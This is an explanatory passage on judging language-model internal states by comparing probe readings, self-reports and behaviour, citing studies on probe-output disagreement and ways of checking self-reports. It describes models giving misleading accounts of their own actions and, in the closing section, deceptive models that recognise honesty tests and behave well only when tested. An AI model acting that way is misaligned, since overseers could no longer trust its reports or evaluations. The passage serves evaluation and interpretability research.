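Even as evidence about the model's state, the usual readings share several sources of error, most obviously the activations themselves. Martorell and Bianchi compared models' ratings of their own happiness with two probe readings, one taken before the answer and one at its first token. They calculated the rating from the output at that first token too, so the rating and the later probe reading came from the same activations, a few layers apart. This may partly explain why those two matched much better than the rating and the earlier reading did. Over the ten turns of a conversation, the earlier readings for happiness, interest and focus fell on average, while the ratings rose.

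The prompt can also produce agreement. Singh and colleagues found that probes on the input alone did at least as well as the models' own reports at predicting how strongly the models represented conflicting answers. The probes also did at least as well as the reports at predicting labels based on the direction in which the models' activations varied most.

*Why2Speak* (2026) points out that a probe applied after a model has explained itself can recover information copied from the explanation. If it does, its agreement with the explanation is not evidence that the explanation describes the model's earlier reasoning. A researcher could avoid this by applying the probe before the reasoning starts, but the model may not represent the explanation yet.

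Training text affects the readings too. Language models tend to output probable text, and *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its truth probes may track likelihood or coherence instead of belief. If they do, a model could affirm a falsehood that many people repeat, perhaps including the labellers, and the probe could also score it as true.

To make the readings more independent, a researcher has to remove these shared causes. She can take a probe reading before asking the model anything, or choose statements on which the facts and popular opinion differ. A second probe trained on the same activations and labels would add very little independent evidence. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes inferring a model's beliefs from how people trained it or from the facts in its prompt, which requires no reading of the model. Errors in these inferences should be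 mostly unrelated to errors in a probe. But the training or the prompt may not have given the model the intended belief, as with the most absurd of the implanted claims.

### When a probe and an output disagree

Disagreements between two readings can show how independent they are, since readings with identical errors would never differ. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) studied disagreements between probes and outputs in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. Earlier studies had found that probes were slightly more accurate than the models' own answers, and some researchers took this as a sign that the models were lying.

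Liu and colleagues distinguished three kinds of disagreement. In confabulation, the model gives a confident wrong answer and the probe is uncertain. In "deception", which they put in quotation marks because they make no claim about intentions, the output is confidently wrong while the probe is confidently right. In heterogeneity, the probe does better on some questions and the output on others. The table shows their results for GPT-J as percentages of correct answers.

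| Method | General yes-or-no questions | School science | True and false assertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output | 61.8 | 84.1 | 50.4 |
| Probe | 62.5 | 88.6 | 71.0 |
| Weighted average of the two | 62.7 | 90.5 | 71.3 |

If the models had mostly been lying, the probe should often have been confidently right while the output was confidently wrong. This was rare on the first two datasets and common only on the third, where the probe also made many errors. Most disagreements occurred when either the probe or the output was uncertain.

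Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration, meaning that answers they gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. The models were often far too confident. In a talk on the paper, Casper (2023) attributed this to an unfair comparison, since the probes had learned from many labelled examples and the models had seen none. After Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on correct answers, its outputs were more accurate than the probe by 6.9% on school science and 4.0% on the assertions, but the probe still did 1.7% better on the general questions.

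In four of the six combinations of model and dataset, a weighted average of the probe and the output did better than the probe alone. This is evidence that their errors were at least partly independent, because combining the two wouldn't help if their errors were always the same.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found an even simpler cause of disagreement. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time, so its answers gave no evidence about which conclusions were valid. A linear probe, tested on forms of argument that weren't in its training data, ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96.4% of the time.

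The model's output scores contained most of the same information. Its "YES" score usually exceeded its "NO" score by more when the conclusion was valid, and this margin ranked the conclusions correctly 88.7% of the time. But "YES" scored higher in every case. Villuri and colleagues corrected this by requiring a larger margin before counting an answer as "YES", with the threshold set using other forms of argument. This raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect.

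In models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the probe ranked conclusions only about one percentage point better than the margin did. Some information was still hidden, since the probe was right on 63.4% of the 82 conclusions that the 4-billion-parameter model judged wrongly. The tasks were artificial and in English, so the gap could be larger elsewhere.

Villuri and colleagues also looked for a cue that the output and the probe might share. With the premises removed, a probe still ranked 81.7% of pairs correctly, so much of what looked like logical judgement came from how plausible the conclusions sounded. They then looked at pairs in which the invalid conclusion used the same words as the valid one but swapped the roles of the people or things. On these pairs, the probe scored 59.2% without the premises and 91.5% with them. Only this kind of test gives much reason to think that the probe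 detects whether a conclusion follows.

The probe may also compute part of the answer itself. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) trained some probes to predict the first digit of a model's own answer to a sum, and others to predict the first digit of the correct answer. The second kind could recover the correct digit even when the model got the sum wrong. These probes were very accurate only in the deeper layers, which suggests that they weren't simply adding the numbers themselves. The paper suggests that they more likely refined partial, noisy information about the result than found a clean copy of it. If so, the complete answer did not exist until the probe assembled it, and the model was not withholding it.

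### Checking a self-report by other means

Barez and colleagues regard self-reports as relatively weak evidence that needs independent validation, and they propose four checks. How much evidence each check adds depends on what it shares with the self-report.

| Check | What the researcher does | How independent it is |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Changes the information that the model claims to have used and sees whether the output changes | Fairly high, because she makes the change herself |
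| Other methods | Looks for the same information with probes or an analysis of the model's circuits | Partial, because these methods read the same activations |
| Rewording and resampling | Asks the same question again, in the same or different words | Low, because a steady error will recur |
| Calibration | Compares the model's confidence in its reports with how often they match its internal mechanisms | Depends on how she identifies the mechanisms |

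Suppose a model reports that it answered "Canberra" because the question mentioned Parliament House. A researcher can replace "Parliament House" with "the main post office" and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the report was probably wrong, although the mention may have been one of several reasons, each sufficient on its own. If she changes an activation instead of the text, she may know what that activation represents only from a probe, in which case the intervention is less independent of the probe than it looks.

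Rewording a question exposes bad reports better than it confirms good ones. If a model gives two contradictory accounts of why it answered "Canberra", they can't both be complete and correct. But if it has learned a standard explanation from human writing, it may give that explanation however the question is worded. Consistent answers therefore show only that their source is stable, as do consistent readings from a single probe.

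Barez and colleagues recommend self-reports for suggesting hypotheses and quickly finding cases that deserve a closer look, but they don't think self-reports can establish that a model has no hidden aims. Once developers use any reading as a training target, it is no longer an independent check, because training can improve the reading without improving what it was meant to measure.

### Behaviour in many settings

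Friedman and Duede want researchers to test behaviour in many settings. They treat conversation as a language model's natural environment and list four things to vary: the model's training and standing instructions, the kind of prompt, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it has access to. They take the idea from neuroscience, and one of their examples is research on weakly electric fish. Scientists had studied how these fish respond to electrical signals applied to the whole body. They had to watch the fish catch prey to learn that prey produce much narrower signals. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

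A model's behaviour and its self-reports have the same origin, since both are outputs of the model. Behaviour is more independent evidence when something other than the model records it. If a model with access to a search engine reports that it looked up Australia's capital, the search engine's log shows whether it did. Friedman and Duede note that models' descriptions of such actions are often misleading.

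Tests in varied settings provide separate evidence only if the model's behaviour in them doesn't share a cause. Suppose an honest model has a 0.95 chance of passing any honesty test, and a deceptive one has a 0.5 chance. If the results are independent, the honest model has a chance of 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, of passing ten tests in a row, and the deceptive one has a chance of about 0.001. Ten passes then favour honesty by about 600 to 1. But suppose half of all deceptive models recognise every test and behave well in it, while the other half never recognise one and always fail. A randomly chosen deceptive model still has a 0.5 chance of passing each test, but it now also has a 0.5 chance of passing all ten, so the ratio falls to 1.2 to 1.

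A researcher who varies the subject of the tests should also vary any cues that could let the model recognize them as tests, such as artificial wording or missing tools.

Behaviour and probe results also stop being independent evidence if the researcher uses one to choose the other. Suppose she keeps the probe direction that best predicts which city the model chooses when booking travel for diplomats. She then needs to test that direction on other behaviour, such as where the model sends a letter addressed to the Australian parliament.
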